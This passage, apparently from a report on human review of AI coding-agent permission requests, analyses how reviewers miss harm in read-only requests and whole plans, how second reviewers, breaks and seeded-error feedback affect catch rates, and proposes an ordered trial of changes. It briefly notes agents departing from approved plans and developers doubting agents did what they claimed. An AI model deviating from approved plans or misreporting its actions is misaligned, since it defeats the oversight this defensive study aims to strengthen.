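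Reviewers can also miss the harm in read-only requests. Of the 107, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Yet reading a file that contains a password can do permanent harm, and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in Zhong's reports. When a prompt shows only "read", people may approve something they would refuse if they knew what was in the file, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The prompt should show the most serious effect first, next to the name of the file or account.

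### Reviewing whole plans

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, but this doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more harm, because nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were harmful. The better argument for plans is that they save reviewers' attention. The software team's ten weekly hours of review allow 18 seconds for each of 2,000 requests. If the agent grouped its work into 100 plans of 20 requests each, reviewers would have six minutes per plan.

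However, reviewers can only reject harmful requests that they can see in the plan. If half of the harmful requests are visible in the plans, even a perfect reviewer will catch only half of them. The agent may also depart from its plan. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action expecting one thing and seeing the agent do another, and 63% of those surveyed had doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

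People also miss errors in the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. None of these groups missed significantly fewer errors than a fourth group that answered no questions.

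The group that examined assumptions missed fewer errors than the group that considered changes, although people rated the second exercise as more helpful. This result is uncertain because the paper's adjusted analysis ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first. That analysis also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

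Teams can also place checks partway through a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules confirmations to minimise total time, including the time to find and redo mistakes. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time than when people confirmed only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the scheduled checks. These results suggest that the schedule is more convenient, but they don't show that it catches more harm. A schedule that minimises time can also omit a check before an action that nobody can redo, so the team would have to add one.

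The team could use the plan to judge whether the agent has understood the task, but should still require separate approval for every severe, irreversible action, even those in an approved plan.

### A second reviewer, breaks and feedback

A second reviewer gives the team another chance to catch a harmful request, but only if both people check it carefully. In the earlier example, two people who would each catch 60% alone caught 72% together at THERP's "high" level of dependence. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and would catch only 40% alone, the pair catches 52%, less than the 60% that one careful reviewer would catch. The hiring case in Gaube and colleagues' study carried this risk.

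To reduce the risk, each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's, and either should be able to block the request. The team should report each person's catches separately. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable requests, the pair could reject almost 6% of them. Reviewing everything twice would halve the number of requests the team can cover. If the team gave second reviews only to its 100 severe, irreversible actions, it would still have time for 100 other reviews a week.

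In Salerno's survey, 39% of developers said they checked an agent's work with another tool or agent. This takes less of people's time than having a second person review the work but, like any extra check, adds little if the second agent relies on the same information as the first.

Breaks and rotation are meant to reduce lapses of attention. Mackworth's radar observers recovered after a half-hour break, but the possible gain at a permission prompt looks small. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so reviewers would still miss about 83% even if breaks kept them at that level. Rotation also requires the new reviewer to learn what the agent is working on. The team's ten reviewers share 300 reviews a week, so few of them would answer 50 prompts in a session anyway.

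Seeded errors can improve reviewing as well as measure it if reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. Feedback may have helped participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fix more silent defects in their second round. But feedback can also just move people's criterion for flagging a case, as it seems to have done in the blood-cell experiment, and that kind of gain will probably fade if the seeding stops.

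### An order of trial for the software team

The team should start with changes that could raise sensitivity, because they can reduce misses without adding false alarms. It can show a warning and give feedback on seeded errors throughout.

| Order | Change | What it should improve | Evidence about misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show the effects of an action and hold file changes for review | Sensitivity | Reports of harm after uninformative prompts; no measured catch rate | Engineering work |
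| 2 | Review the plan, then each severe action | Evidence gathered | No test against single commands | Reading time; harm the plan doesn't show |
| 3 | Have the developer state the expected changes first | Sensitivity and criterion | A related method cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%; other forcing methods failed | Effort and false alarms |
| 4 | Add a second reviewer for severe actions | Number of independent checks | Depends on how independent the reviewers are | Twice the review time |
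| 5 | Set a longer minimum review time | Evidence gathered | Helped in one experiment, but not alone in the next | Delay |

The team should test one change at a time, assigning sessions at random to the old and new versions and seeding errors at the same rate in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 30%, it would need about 200 seeded errors, half in each version, which would take ten weeks at 20 a week.

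Even if reviewers caught 30% of the harmful actions that the automated check misses, instead of 5%, about eight a year would still get through, so the team should tighten the agent's permissions without waiting for these trials.

A change has failed if reviewers reject more requests without catching more seeded errors. Suppose they still catch 60% of seeded errors after a change, but the share of acceptable requests they wrongly reject rises from 3% to 10%. In a week of 300 reviews, that is about 20 more needless rejections. If reviewers had only become stricter, their catch rate should have risen to about 80%. But their d′, which measures how well they tell harmful requests from acceptable ones, has fallen from about 2.1 to 1.5, so the team should withdraw the change.
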